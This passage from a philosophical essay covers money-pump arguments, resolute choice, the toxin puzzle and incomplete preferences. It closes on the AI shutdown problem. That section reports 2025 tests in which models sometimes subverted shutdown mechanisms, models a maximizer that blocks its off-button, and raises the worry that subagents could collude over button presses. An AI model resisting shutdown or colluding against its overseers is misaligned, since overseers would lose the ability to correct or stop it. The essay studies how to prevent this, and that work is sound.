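A model with intentions clearly predicts what people do in these games better than a maximizer with no penalty for planning. It is less clear that people fall short of any standard of rationality. The destinations were equally good, so sticking to the first choice added only some extra steps, and Cheng and colleagues suggest that commitment may reduce computation and make people easier for others to predict. A maximizer that was penalized for replanning might also keep its original destination after a drift. Such a model would have more trouble explaining the players who gave up a flexible path, because they could have taken it and decided later. To explain them, it would also need a penalty for leaving the choice of destination open, and with both penalties it would behave very much like Bratman's planner.

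## Whether keeping to a plan defeats the money pumps

The players in those navigation games took a few extra steps because they kept to a destination. In a money pump, an agent who keeps to a plan can save money, because the trader relies on her making a new choice at every offer.

The coffee drinker prefers cup A to B, B to C, and C to A. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz 2020) presents a money pump that works on her even if she foresees every offer. She starts with A and ten coins, and can pay a coin to stop trading at node 1, swap A for B at node 2, or swap A for C at node 3.

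| How she chooses | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, aiming for A | Refuses to pay | Refuses B | Takes C | C and 10 coins |
| Sophisticated | Pays | not reached | not reached | A and 9 coins |
| Resolute, aiming for A | Refuses to pay | Refuses B | Refuses C | A and 10 coins |

A naive agent starts a plan that has a good result without asking whether she will finish it. With cyclic preferences no result is best, but Gustafsson describes a rule that rejects an option only if she prefers some other option both to it and to everything it beats. The rule rejects A with nine coins, because A with ten meets both conditions, and allows the rest. So the naive drinker never pays in this pump, though she doesn't get the cup she aimed for. She can lose money in the simpler pump, where each of three trades costs a coin. She may make two trades to get B, then accept the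 third and end up with A and seven coins.

Edward McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) proposes resolute choice, in which an agent picks a plan at the outset and carries out every step. This is easy for the coffee drinker at the first two nodes, because she is on her way to A with ten coins and prefers that to what the trader is offering. At node 3, only A and C are left, and she has to refuse C to keep to her plan, even though she prefers it to A.

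She faces the same difficulty if she aims for a different cup. To get C, she has to pass up B at node 2, although she prefers B to C. To get B, she has to pass up A with nine coins at node 1, although she prefers that to B.

She also needs a plan worth adopting. In *Money Pump with Foresight*, Rabinowicz calls a cycle "benign" if at least one of its options is worth choosing when all are available, and "vicious" if none is. Suppose someone compares three flats on rent, size and location, and prefers whichever of two flats wins on more counts. Her preferences can form a cycle, yet she might reasonably think that each flat is worth choosing when all three are available. If she thought that none was, she would have no plan to be resolute about. McClennen avoids this problem by assuming that every set of options contains one worth choosing.

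### Refusing the cup she prefers

Gustafsson thinks a rational agent has no reason to keep to the plan at node 3. The agent's preferences are supposed to cover everything she cares about, so if she prefers C on the whole, nothing is left to weigh against it. Her reason for adopting the plan was to avoid paying a coin, but by node 3 she keeps the coin whichever cup she takes.

*Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a post on an AI-alignment forum, objects that Gustafsson's agents seem to have no memory and could just look at the whole decision tree. But the sophisticated drinker still pays even though she can remember everything and study the whole tree. Gustafsson assumes that only the options still open to her should guide her choice.

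McClennen's own explanation of resolve is that adopting a plan changes how the agent later evaluates her options, so the coffee drinker prefers A by the time she reaches node 3. Gustafsson replies that if she has to give up her cyclic preferences to escape the money pump, the argument against them has succeeded. This seems right as a criticism of the preferences, but it settles less about how she will behave, since the change might last only as long as the plan and she could have the same cycle again tomorrow.

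Gustafsson also argues that adopting a plan in a way that changes an agent's preferences, or makes her unable to deviate, is an extra option, like Ulysses having himself tied to the mast. The original decision tree doesn't contain this option, and a trader could make it too expensive to use. Rabinowicz disagrees, at least about agents who could still change their minds. A resolute agent "is not a robot", he says, and has to decide at each node whether to go on, so her plan is a series of choices that were already in the tree.

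### Judging the whole plan

McClennen and the philosopher David Gauthier judge an agent by how her whole plan turns out. According to MacIntosh (2022), Gauthier's 1994 article "Assure and Threaten" holds that rational choice aims to make one's life go as well as possible, and that the right way to deliberate is whichever way achieves this. But Gauthier adds that it is never rational to act on an intention if one expects to end up worse off than if one had never formed it.

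Suppose a farmer promises to help with her neighbour's harvest next week if he helps with hers today. She gains 10 from his help and loses 4 by returning it. Next week she could avoid that loss by staying at home, but keeping the promise still leaves her 6 better off than if she had never made it, so it passes Gauthier's test. Now suppose she threatens that, unless he helps, she will do something that makes them each lose 4, and he refuses. Carrying out the threat would leave her 4 worse off than if she had never made it, so it fails the test. If she expects him to refuse, she shouldn't form the intention to carry it out.

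The coffee drinker's plan passes because if she refuses C, she has A and ten coins, and without the plan she would have had A and nine. Gustafsson replies that this is the wrong comparison at node 3, where the alternative to A is a cup she likes better.

According to *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, the agent must be able to defend the plan both when she makes it and when she acts on it, and planning saves resources that she values at both times. McClennen therefore doesn't simply give the earlier self authority over the later one. At node 3, the drinker can't defend this particular refusal by pointing to the coin, but she can defend a general policy of keeping to her plans, because she will meet other traders and would otherwise pay each of them.

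I don't see how either side could refute the other using the decision tree alone. Two drinkers with the same preferences face the same offers, and the one who follows Gustafsson's principle ends up a coin poorer. Gustafsson can accept this and say that the other drinker did better by choosing irrationally at the end.

### The toxin puzzle

Bratman and McClennen both think earlier plans should count in later decisions, but they disagree about a puzzle that Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A billionaire offers an agent a million dollars if, at midnight, she intends to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make her sick but do no lasting harm. In McClennen's version, a machine also tests whether she has the capacity to act on the intention. If she passes, she gets the money in the morning, before it is time to drink.

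To use invented numbers, the money is worth 100 to her and being sick is worth −1. If she intends to drink and does, she gets 99. But by the afternoon she either has the money or doesn't, and drinking would only leave her 1 worse off. If she knows at midnight that she will see it this way, she won't intend to drink, and she ends up with 0. Gauthier's test favours drinking, because 99 is more than she would have had without the intention. McClennen agrees that she should be resolute and drink.

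Van Hees and Roy (2007), in *Intentions, Decisions and Rationality*, explain why an ordinary decision tree has trouble with this case. If intentions have effects only through the actions they lead to, an ideal agent's intentions are just plans of action, which the tree already contains, and they only help break ties between equally good plans. But the billionaire pays for the intention itself, so the theory needs an extension to represent the reward. Even then, the agent can't both act as she intended and get the highest payoff available in the afternoon.

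McClennen argues that Bratman's own theory supports drinking the toxin. Bratman justifies stable habits partly by the benefits of coordinating with one's later self, and at midnight the agent needs that kind of coordination with her afternoon self. Bratman accepts that coordination can bring benefits beyond saving time on deliberation, but he still thinks she shouldn't drink, because making herself sick for the sake of the policy would clearly be what Smart calls rule-worship.

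Bratman restricts the agent's habits of reconsideration to cases that aren't obvious. He doesn't claim that any good habit has an exception for obvious cases, because the toxin puzzle suggests that a habit without the exception can have better consequences (worth 99 instead of 0).

The same restriction seems to leave the coffee drinker open to the pump. At node 3 it is obvious to her that she prefers C, so on Bratman's view she should reconsider, and she then takes C. If she foresees this at node 1, she can't count on keeping A, so she pays.

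### Regret and distrust

In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*, an essay from the late 1990s, Bratman (2009) looks for a position between sophistication and resolve. His example of temptation is Ann, who likes beer with dinner and a good book afterwards, but can't concentrate on the book if she has more than one beer. Before dinner she prefers one beer and the book. After the first beer she prefers a second, and after dinner she will prefer the book again. A sophisticated Ann expects to have the second beer, so she can't settle on having only one.

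Bratman's solution is a "no-regret" condition, which lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) divide into two parts. At the end of the plan, the agent must be glad if she kept to it and regret it if she didn't. Ann meets both conditions, so she should stop at one beer even though she now wants another. The agent in the toxin puzzle meets neither, since she would be glad to have avoided a pointless sickness.

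In the student paper *Bratman on Intending*, Alberts objects that Bratman lets the agent intend to drink the toxin, collect the money and then change her mind, although nobody can intend to do what she knows she won't do. That principle is sound, but Bratman's 1992 paper already accepts that an agent who foresees her change of mind won't get the money. *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self* (2010) claims to have a counterexample to the no-regret account, and proposes that an agent looking back should ask whether she was right to trust her earlier self.

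The no-regret condition doesn't help the coffee drinker either. Her preferences don't change during the dealings, so if she takes C at node 3, she will still prefer it to A afterwards. She may wish she had taken B at node 2, but that gives her no reason to keep A.

Ann's plan protects her from a preference that won't last, but a plan can also protect an agent from beliefs she has reason to distrust. In an example from Rabinowicz, someone thinks there is a 1/5 chance that she will be too sceptical about a claim H tomorrow and give it a credence of 1/2. She now thinks that the right credence in that case will be 3/4. A bookmaker sells her two bets today. One costs 1 and pays 5 if she becomes sceptical. The other costs 15 and pays 20 if H is true, with a refund if she doesn't become sceptical. Both are fair by her present credences. If she does become sceptical, he offers to buy the second bet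 back for 10, which will then seem fair to her.

She loses 1 whether or not she becomes sceptical. If she doesn't, she loses 1 on the first bet. If she does, she gains 4 on the first bet but loses 5 by selling back the second. Foresight doesn't prevent this if the bookmaker adds a small bonus to each bet and will make tomorrow's offer whatever she does today. A resolute agent buys both bets and refuses to sell the second back.

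Resolve is well justified here because she thinks her judgment will be worse tomorrow. The coffee drinker has no such reason to overrule herself at node 3. Rabinowicz concludes that resolve is a desirable ability but not a requirement of rationality. He compares an agent over time to a married couple with a joint bank account, who can lose money to a trader because they want different things, though neither is irrational. He proposes that an agent should choose among the plans she expects to carry out if she adopts them. Refusing every offer is one of those plans if the coffee drinker knows she keeps her resolutions, but if she knows she doesn't, she should pay the coin.

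### Building in resolve

The designer of an artificial planner could determine its ability to keep resolutions, and only needs a policy that works well in the long run. Bratman therefore conjectured in 1992 that McClennen's stronger policy, which makes no exception for obvious cases, may suit such a planner better than it suits a human.

Bratman conjectures this but doesn't test it. The conjecture is most plausible where others respond to what the machine is disposed to do, as the billionaire does. It gives less support to building a machine with cyclic preferences and enough resolve to manage them. To compare policies by their consequences, the designer has to rank the consequences, and a designer with a consistent ranking could remove the cycle by giving the machine that ranking. The conjecture also assumes that the machine won't question its policies. If it did, Smart's charge would apply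 to it too.

### Valuing packages of choices

In 1986, the philosopher Frederic Schick suggested another escape, valuing a package of trades as a whole instead of each trade separately. An agent whose credences in heads and tails are 0.6 and 0.7 would pay 0.6 apples for a ticket worth one apple on heads, and 0.7 for a ticket worth one apple on tails. Together the tickets cost 1.3 apples and are certain to pay one. But she can add up the prices and refuse the pair, since two things worth having separately needn't be worth having together. Rabinowicz thinks anyone with a little logical insight would do this when the bets come all at once.

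Avoiding the money pump is harder when the trades come one after another. At node 1, the coffee drinker can see that refusing every offer is a better package than paying. At node 3, she has two packages left: three refusals and cup A, or two refusals and cup C. If she ranks the second higher, she takes C, and thinking about packages hasn't protected her. If she ranks the first higher, she keeps A, but she needs no resolve to do so because she prefers that package.

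In that case, though, she no longer prefers C to A in the sense the pump requires. She prefers C to A in an ordinary choice, but prefers having A and keeping to her plan over having C and breaking it. Once keeping or breaking the plan counts as part of the outcome, her preferences among the outcomes in this tree needn't form a cycle, and a utility function may fit them. So this escape denies that she had cyclic preferences rather than defending them against the pump.

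Gustafsson thinks she isn't entitled to the new description. He asks why she would care at node 3 about a plan that no longer serves its purpose. He thinks a preference for not being pumped doesn't entitle her to it either, because once she can no longer get a cup of A for free, that loss is a sunk cost. He admits that this restricts what people may rationally care about, which a purely formal decision theory wouldn't do. This seems too strict to me, since plenty of people care about finishing what they started.

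A more useful test is whether she has the same preference when she isn't facing a money pump. If she would give up a coin to keep to a plan on a day with no trader around, then she values keeping to plans, and a description of her preferences should include that. If she has the preference only when she faces a money pump, adding it to the description just restates that she avoided the loss.

### The price under each axiom

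How much resolve costs an agent, and how well she can justify it, depend on which axiom her preferences violate.

With cyclic preferences, the justification is weak. Gustafsson points out that the coffee drinker preferred C to A even when she made her plan, so the refusal at node 3 goes against her earlier preference as well as her present one. Her only justification for refusing is that an agent who would refuse C doesn't have to pay at node 1.

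An agent who violates Independence has a better case for keeping to her plan. In the pump for Independence, she starts with a coin toss that gives her a 90% chance of $5 million if it lands tails. If it does, the trader will offer to swap that chance for a certain million. A resolute agent refuses to pay him to go away, and refuses the swap too. She ranked this plan highest before the toss, so her earlier preference supports it. But after tails, she turns down a certain million that she now prefers, and one time in ten she gets nothing.

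Keeping to a plan doesn't help an agent who violates Continuity by paying a fixed fee to remove any risk of death, however small. From the start, she prefers to pay, so her best plan is to pay.

A resolute agent can violate Independence, or have a benign cycle, and still avoid the dominated strategies in these pumps. This weakens the first step of the coherence argument, which is used to predict what capable agents will do on the grounds that they avoid losses. The resolute agent avoids these losses too, although Gustafsson may be right that she is irrational when she refuses what she prefers.

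Bratman's more modest planner may also avoid the money pumps, but for a different reason. If she has settled on A and her filter rules out the trader's offers before she compares the cups, she never faces the conflict at node 3. This protects her only while she ignores the offers, and the same filter would make her miss a trader with a better cup.

In each of these cases, a resolute agent who compares her options has to turn down something she strictly prefers. An agent with a preferential gap between two options might not have to, because she prefers neither to the other when she chooses.

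## Whether a planner can leave its preferences incomplete

A preferential gap can look like indifference, because in both cases the agent has no preference between the options in front of her.

### Gaps and ties

The philosopher Elliott Thornley uses small improvements to distinguish indifference from a gap in preferences. Someone choosing between two pots, each holding ten one-dollar bills, will have no preference. If adding an eleventh bill to one pot makes her prefer it, she was indifferent. She may also have no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, but adding a dollar to the egg may not give her one, in which case she has a gap.

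Because she has to pick something, she could take the egg on Monday and the album on Tuesday whether she is indifferent or has a gap in her preferences. To tell which, an observer has to see what she does when one of the options gets slightly better or worse.

No single utility function can represent a gap. If the egg and the egg plus a dollar both have the same utility as the album, then the dollar adds no utility. But she prefers the egg plus a dollar to the egg alone.

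Decision theorists therefore often model such an agent with a set of utility functions. She prefers X to Y only if X scores higher on every function in the set, and she has a gap where the functions rank the two differently. Nau, in *The shape of incomplete preferences* (2006), derives a model of this kind by dropping Completeness from a standard list of axioms. Preferences that satisfy the remaining axioms correspond to a convex set of expected utilities, meaning that any weighted average of two members is also in the set.

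Suppose someone scores jobs for pay and enjoyment. Job A scores (10, 0). Job A-minus is the same job with slightly lower pay, and scores (9, 0). Job B scores (0, 10). She thinks pay should get between 0.4 and 0.6 of the total weight, but has no more exact view.

| Job | Total if pay counts for 0.6 | Total if pay counts for 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| A = (10, 0) | 6 | 4 |
| A-minus = (9, 0) | 5.4 | 3.6 |
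| B = (0, 10) | 4 | 6 |

A beats A-minus on both totals, so she prefers it. She has a gap between A and B and another between A-minus and B. A large enough improvement can close a gap. If B's enjoyment rose to 16, its totals would be 6.4 and 9.6, and she would prefer B to A.

The model is for an agent who has no single weighting, perhaps because working one out would take more effort than it is worth. If she were instead unsure which weight is correct and had credences about it, she could average the totals and rank all three jobs.

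### The pump for Completeness

The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for such agents in 1997, and Gustafsson discusses it in his book. The job-seeker has an offer of A and knows what will happen next:

- Node 1: she can accept A, which ends the dealings, or swap it for B.
- Node 2: she can keep B, or swap it for A-minus.

She doesn't prefer A to B, so she may make the first swap. She doesn't prefer B to A-minus, so she may make the second. If she makes both, she ends up with A-minus when she could have kept A, the same job with better pay.

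The coffee drinker has to pay if she chooses afresh at each node, but the job-seeker's preferences never force her to take the loss. She could have stopped at either node without giving up anything she preferred. Her preferences don't rule out the loss, though, and foresight alone doesn't help, because when she looks ahead to node 2 she finds both options acceptable.

In 2023, Thornley proposed closing this loophole with a policy of never choosing an option worse than one you have already turned down. If the job-seeker gives up A at node 1, she keeps B at node 2. She can still choose either A or B at the start.

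He also proved that this policy never requires an agent to act against a strict preference if her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which trades are coming, and she can use backward induction. Suppose she turned down A at node 1 and now has to choose between X and Y. The policy could force her to act against a strict preference only by ruling out X, because X is worse than A, and leaving her with Y, even though she prefers X to Y. But then she prefers A to X and X to Y, so by transitivity she also prefers A to Y. She would have foreseen that both options at node 2 are worse than A and taken A at node 1, so she would never have reached node 2. Thornley says the proof extends easily to trees with more outcomes.

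The coffee drinker doesn't satisfy the first assumption, which is why her plan eventually requires her to refuse a cup she prefers. An agent who doesn't satisfy one of the other two may still end up with a dominated result, but Thornley would then blame her lack of information or foresight, not her preferences.

Under Gustafsson's principle, only the options still open to the job-seeker should guide her choice, so it shouldn't matter at node 2 that she turned down A. Thornley answers that this is irrelevant to anyone designing or predicting an artificial agent, because the agent can make a plan and stick to it whether or not philosophers call that irrational. His answer is more convincing here than it would be for cyclic preferences, because the job-seeker's plan only requires her to choose between options she doesn't rank.

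### What is left of the coherence argument

Thornley concluded that there are no coherence theorems, meaning theorems showing that an agent will risk dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximizing expected utility. The representation theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage aren't about dominated strategies. Arguments about sure losses from bets only constrain an agent's credences. Wald's theorem is about dominated policies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Money-pump arguments are meant to establish what these results don't, but they need assumptions about how agents choose, so their conclusions aren't theorems.

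The objection to Completeness is more damaging than the complaint about the word "theorem", since Yudkowsky had already conceded that his own demonstrations weren't proofs. Gustafsson's money pumps for the other axioms presuppose Completeness. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but doesn't prefer A to C, which violates Transitivity. If she is indifferent between A and C, a trader can get her to swap A for C by adding any bonus, however small. If she instead has a preferential gap between them, a small bonus may not be enough, so the trader can't be sure she will swap. Thornley thinks Omohundro overlooked this case when he derived a full ranking from the absence of cycles. Only the pump for strictly cyclic preferences remains, and avoiding such cycles is a much weaker condition than having a utility function.

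### Plans between options that nothing ranks

A related problem in the philosophy of planning is how an agent should act after she picks one of two options without a decisive reason to prefer it. One answer is that deciding gives her a reason to go on. Broome (2001), in *Are Intentions Reasons?*, argues that intentions are not reasons, but that consistency requires her to act on an intention for as long as she has it. When values are incommensurable, so that no reason makes either option the correct one, this requirement gives her conduct some consistency, but her decision remains fragile because she may drop the intention without a reason.

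That requirement doesn't seem enough to protect the job-seeker. She can intend to take B, drop that intention for no reason, form a new intention to take A-minus, and carry it out. She acts on her current intention at every step and still loses some pay.

In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, Bratman (2017) gives plans a stronger role. He asks what it takes for people to govern their actions over time and not only at a moment, and he sees plans as a guard against shuffling between incomparable options. Under his modest conservatism, the job-seeker has some reason to continue with B once she has settled on it.

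If that reason only adds a little weight to B's side, though, it could leave her undecided, just as adding a dollar to the egg does, because a gap can survive small improvements. The plan works better if it settles the question and filters out options that conflict with it, as Bratman says plans do, so that she doesn't compare B with A-minus at all.

This is broader than Thornley's policy, which only blocks swaps that leave her worse off than an option she gave up. Thornley's policy would let her go from B back to A, while a Bratmanian planner would tend to stay with B. Staying is no worse by her own preferences, and it requires less memory. Someone following Thornley's policy has to remember what she has turned down, but a planner only has to remember that she chose B, unless she reconsiders the choice.

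### Petersen's general result

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) extends Thornley's argument to choices with uncertain outcomes. Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even in cases like the job-seeker's, where its preferences would allow the loss but not require it.

His rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, has two steps. The agent first finds the plans that its preferences now allow. Among those, it may pick any plan that wasn't strictly worse than a plan available earlier. At node 2, B and A-minus both pass the first step, but A-minus fails the second because A was available at the start and was better. The second step only narrows down the plans that passed the first, so it never makes the agent pick something it disprefers.

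Petersen doesn't need full transitivity. He assumes only that the agent has no cycle of preferences with a strict preference somewhere in it. An agent that follows his rule is then invulnerable under each of the main approaches to choice over time:

- A naive agent is invulnerable if it knows how the tree will unfold. It is also invulnerable under uncertainty, provided that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards.
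- A sophisticated agent is invulnerable even without that proviso, for example when someone has tried to predict its later choice. Backward induction without the second step of the rule isn't enough, because it only compares the options at each node.
- A resolute agent is the easiest case, because its plan was acceptable at the outset.

The proofs hold for finite trees of any size. But the rule requires the agent to compare whole plans, which Pollock thought limited agents usually can't do. A real planner could follow the rule only for the part of the tree she has considered, and could still lose from trades she didn't think of. The same is true of a limited agent with complete preferences.

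### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky responded to Thornley that he could exploit an agent with incomplete preferences. Whenever the agent couldn't compare two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helped complete a money pump. The agent presumably wouldn't object, since it has no preference either way. Thornley's policy is meant to answer this argument by giving the agent grounds to object to the one swap that would complete the pump.

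Yudkowsky also thought the policy proved too little. A rock has no preferences, so it never follows a dominated strategy either, and nobody thinks this refutes the coherence argument. He asked for an example of something powerful that steers the future, isn't dominated, and can't be viewed as a maximizer, along with a description of what it does. Thornley replied that the rock is a poor comparison because it can be described as indifferent between everything, which makes its preferences complete. A powerful agent with gaps in its preferences can have strong preferences about almost everything else.

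Elsewhere in the discussion, he described behaviour that comes closer to what Yudkowsky wanted. An agent swaps A for B, then swaps B back for A, and then refuses to swap A for a slightly improved B. If the first two swaps showed that it was indifferent between A and B, it should have accepted the third. Yet it never ends up with anything worse than an option it gave up.

This shows that the behaviour is possible, but not that capable systems are likely to show it. Thornley accepts that people who try to build the most powerful agent they can may well end up with something close to an expected-utility maximizer, but he denies that a capable agent with gaps in its preferences must become one to avoid dominated strategies.

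### Whether following the policy fills the gaps

Another objection is that an agent who remembers her past choices and makes later ones consistent with them will come to behave as if her preferences were complete. Suppose the job-seeker has a job that scores (20, 20), and she knows that her employer will offer her two changes in turn. The first lowers pay by 10 and raises enjoyment by 8. The second raises pay by 8 and lowers enjoyment by 10. She has a gap about each change, but accepting both would leave her with (18, 18), which is worse in both respects.

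Under Thornley's policy, once she accepts the first change she has to refuse the second. Her choices then look like those of someone who values a point of enjoyment at 1.25 points of pay or more. A longer series of offers will produce more such evidence. If she can also randomize, then by reasoning like Wald's, any plan that no alternative beats on all her utility functions is best according to some weighted average of them. So when she foresees a whole problem, her choices in it will fit a single utility function.

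Petersen calls this worry "trammelling". He answers it by distinguishing the options an agent's preferences allow from the one it happens to take. He imagines a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but this doesn't mean it preferred hay. It might go to the water if it faced the same choice again.

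Unforeseen options are harder to handle. Suppose that the job-seeker chooses B over A-plus, which scores (11, 0), and someone then unexpectedly offers her A in exchange for B. She has no preference between A and B, but the policy makes her refuse because A is worse than the A-plus she turned down. The gap between A and B has therefore closed in her behaviour, since she acts as if she preferred B, though she could still accept A-plus if it came back.

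*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* sets a limit on how far this can go. Petersen sorts options into classes, where the agent can compare any two options within a class but none across classes. However many unforeseen choices the agent faces, its choice will stay arbitrary among at least as many options as there are classes. This limit doesn't apply to the job-seeker, because her options don't form such classes. She can compare a job scoring (0, 16) with both A and B, though she can't compare A with B. The limit is more useful for an agent whose incomparable options would stay incomparable however much one of them improved.

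Wentworth, an AI-alignment researcher, isn't satisfied with the distinction between allowed and chosen options. As he understands Petersen's rule, the agent picks a plan at the first moment and then behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. He thinks this just moves all the trammelling to the start. His objection seems right for predicting what an agent will do after it has chosen a plan. It matters less for predicting what the agent will choose, or whether it will give up anything to get one option instead of another.

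### Wentworth and Lorell's contract

Wentworth once thought that systems with incomplete preferences could avoid dominated strategies. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell argue against this, claiming that such a system would do better by committing itself to fill the gaps in its preferences. They compare the system to two people sharing a pizza, each with a veto.

| Utility for | Sausage | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Mushroom | Cheese |
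|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| David | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

From time to time, someone offers to replace John and David's current pizza with a randomly chosen one, and they accept only if both prefer the new one. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but as a pair they don't rank anchovy against either. John vetoes a move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a move from anchovy to pepperoni. So they can miss a route from mushroom through anchovy to pepperoni, which both would have preferred to staying with mushroom.

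Before any offers arrive, they could sign a contract in which each gives up one of these vetoes. Their joint ranking would then be complete, with sausage first, followed by pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese. The contract might be unfair to David if offers to switch from anchovy to pepperoni were much more common than offers to switch from mushroom to anchovy. Wentworth and Lorell therefore let a random draw decide which promises are binding.

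Suppose that over 100 evenings, John's promise would change ten mushroom pizzas to anchovy, and David's would change twenty anchovy pizzas to pepperoni. If David's promise binds with probability 1/2, it will change ten on average. The expected number of anchovy pizzas then stays the same, while ten pepperoni pizzas replace ten mushroom ones on average. John and David each gain 1 unit of utility per pizza replaced.

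An agent with gaps can't dismiss this by saying that she doesn't rank anchovy against the others. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (2025), by Francis and Gustafsson, argues that an agent must prefer one gamble to another if the first offers the same chances of outcomes she prefers. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two boxes holds the egg and which holds the album, and someone adds a dollar to the left box. However the coin lands, she has a gap between the contents of the two boxes. But the left box gives her an even chance of the egg or the album, each with an extra dollar, so on this principle she should prefer it. The pizza contract is the same kind of improvement, since it only moves probability from mushroom to pepperoni.

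Thornley replies that an agent with foresight has already made this improvement. The pair in the example consider each offer as if it were the last. Thornley has the agent compare whole sequences of trades and reject any sequence if another is at least as good on all of the agent's utility functions and better on one. An agent that knows it can trade mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni will make the first trade to reach the second, so it doesn't need a contract. An agent without foresight might gain from a contract, but it won't notice what it is missing, so the loss won't motivate it to change.

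Wentworth answered that foresight isn't the real difficulty, because an agent can plan ahead and still not know which offers will come. Thornley extends his rule to this case by treating the uncertain future as a lottery. Suppose the job-seeker can keep A, or move to B with an even chance of a later offer of A-plus, which she would accept. Moving gives her an expected score of (5.5, 5), which totals 5.3 if pay has a weight of 0.6 and 5.2 if it has a weight of 0.4. Keeping A totals 6 and 4 under the same weights. Since each option scores higher under one of the weights, she has a gap between them and may take either.

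A critic could insist that she should move, because moving will never leave her with something she prefers less than A, and half the time it gives her something she prefers. Thornley shows that this principle leads in a circle. Each option below would have to be better than the next:

1. B for certain.
2. B-minus or A-plus, depending on a coin toss.
3. A for certain.
4. A-minus or B-plus, depending on a coin toss.
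5. B for certain.

In each comparison, one result of the toss gives her something better and the other gives her something she can't rank. An agent who followed the principle would therefore have cyclic preferences, which are much easier to exploit than incomplete ones.

Wentworth and Lorell also argue, and Thornley largely accepts, that a designer with foresight, or a process such as evolution or training, could fill the gaps in the preferences of an agent that lacks foresight. Even then, filling a gap helps only if some situations are more likely than others. Suppose the agent is equally likely to face a case where choosing B leads to A-plus and one where choosing A leads to B-plus. If it chooses A with probability p, it misses an improvement with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5, whatever p is. If the first case has a probability of 0.6, making the agent always choose B lowers its chance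 of missing an improvement to 0.4. Giving the agent foresight lowers that chance to zero and lets it keep the gap. So a designer has some reason to remove gaps, but a better reason to build an agent that looks ahead.

### Agents that don't mind when they are shut down

Thornley's interest in gaps comes from the shutdown problem. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes this as designing agents that shut down when someone presses a button, don't try to cause or prevent the pressing, and otherwise do their tasks well. The paper cites tests in which several models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

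Complete preferences make it harder to keep an agent indifferent to shutdown. If an agent with complete preferences is exactly indifferent between an early and a late shutdown, any small improvement to the late one gives it a reason to stay on. Thornley argues that an agent that discriminates between outcomes finely enough to be useful will therefore often care whether someone presses the shutdown button.

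He proposes to give the agent preferences between possible "lives" of the same length, but none between lives of different lengths, however much either life is improved. He shows that this, together with some other conditions, makes the agent maximize expected utility while ignoring the probabilities of the different lengths. The agent then behaves as if it were certain that it couldn't affect when it will be shut down.

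Suppose such an agent only wants to make paperclips, and blocking the button would use up enough resources to make one paperclip.

| Action | Paperclips if shut down early | Paperclips if shut down late | Chance of late shutdown | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 4 | 10 | 0.5 | 7 |
| Block the button | 3 | 9 | 0.9 | 8.4 |

An ordinary maximizer blocks the button because 8.4 is more than 7. Thornley's agent compares the actions separately for each length of life. Blocking gives it one paperclip fewer at each length, so it leaves the button alone. The main attraction of the design is that it works even when the agent has a bad goal. But it works only if blocking the button loses the agent some paperclips. Otherwise the agent would have no reason to choose one action over the other.

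To train such an agent, Thornley gives it less reward when it repeatedly chooses lives of the same length, and prevents it from observing or remembering which lengths it chose before. In a simple version, the agent lives twice. Its first choice earns a reward of 1, and its second earns 1 if the length is different and 1/2 if it is the same. Always choosing a long life earns 1.5 in total. Tossing a fair coin each time earns 1.75 on average, which is the most the agent can earn unless it remembers its first choice and alternates.

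Thornley counts an agent as lacking a preference when it chooses at random in this way. In work from 2024 and 2025, he and his colleagues tried the method on simple reinforcement-learning agents and reported that it worked well. Their results are evidence that training can make agents choose randomly between lengths in small environments. They are weaker evidence about a system that understands what the button is for, since the argument for safety also requires the system to refuse to give anything up to change its chances of being shut down.

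Wentworth raises a different worry by treating the agent as two subagents. One cares only about what happens if someone presses the button, and the other only about what happens if nobody does. Suppose two situations are equally likely. In the first, the agent makes 4 paperclips if someone presses the button and 20 if nobody does. In the second, it makes 12 and 6. If the chance of a press is 1/2 in both situations, the agent makes an average of 8 paperclips with a press and 13 without. But the subagents could agree to prevent a press in the first situation and cause one in the second, which would raise the averages to 12 and 20 and leave the overall chance of a press at 1/2.

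Petersen replies that a single agent with incomplete preferences isn't the same thing as a committee, and that his results show no commitment would predictably make such an agent better off by its own preferences. He does think collusion would be a major obstacle to building the agent out of subagents. His reply leaves open whether a trained system would compare outcomes as Thornley intends or strike bargains of this kind internally.

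Benavoli and colleagues propose giving the shutdown instruction absolute priority over the machine's other tasks, so that no amount of success at those tasks can make up for evading it. This violates Continuity but doesn't rely on gaps in the machine's preferences about shutdown. They use incomplete preferences to model the human instead. People who train AI systems often have to say which of two answers is better even when they can't compare them, so they may choose differently on different days. A machine that assumes their preferences are complete will mistake this for choosing badly.

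Even if training produces the gaps Thornley wants, the agent may not try to keep them. An agent that prefers X to Y has a reason to resist losing that preference, because it would later choose Y, which it now thinks worse. An agent with a gap between X and Y lacks this reason to resist acquiring a preference for X, which would only lead it to choose something it already finds acceptable. Thornley called this a serious limitation of his proposal in 2023. He suggested training the agent to value its current pattern of preferences for its own sake, but said he wouldn't want to rely on this. By 2025 he was arguing that the gaps are maintainable, because an agent that can stick to a plan can avoid money pumps. That removes one motive for filling the gaps, but gives the agent no motive to protect them from other pressures.

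## Whether training and use push agents toward a single utility function

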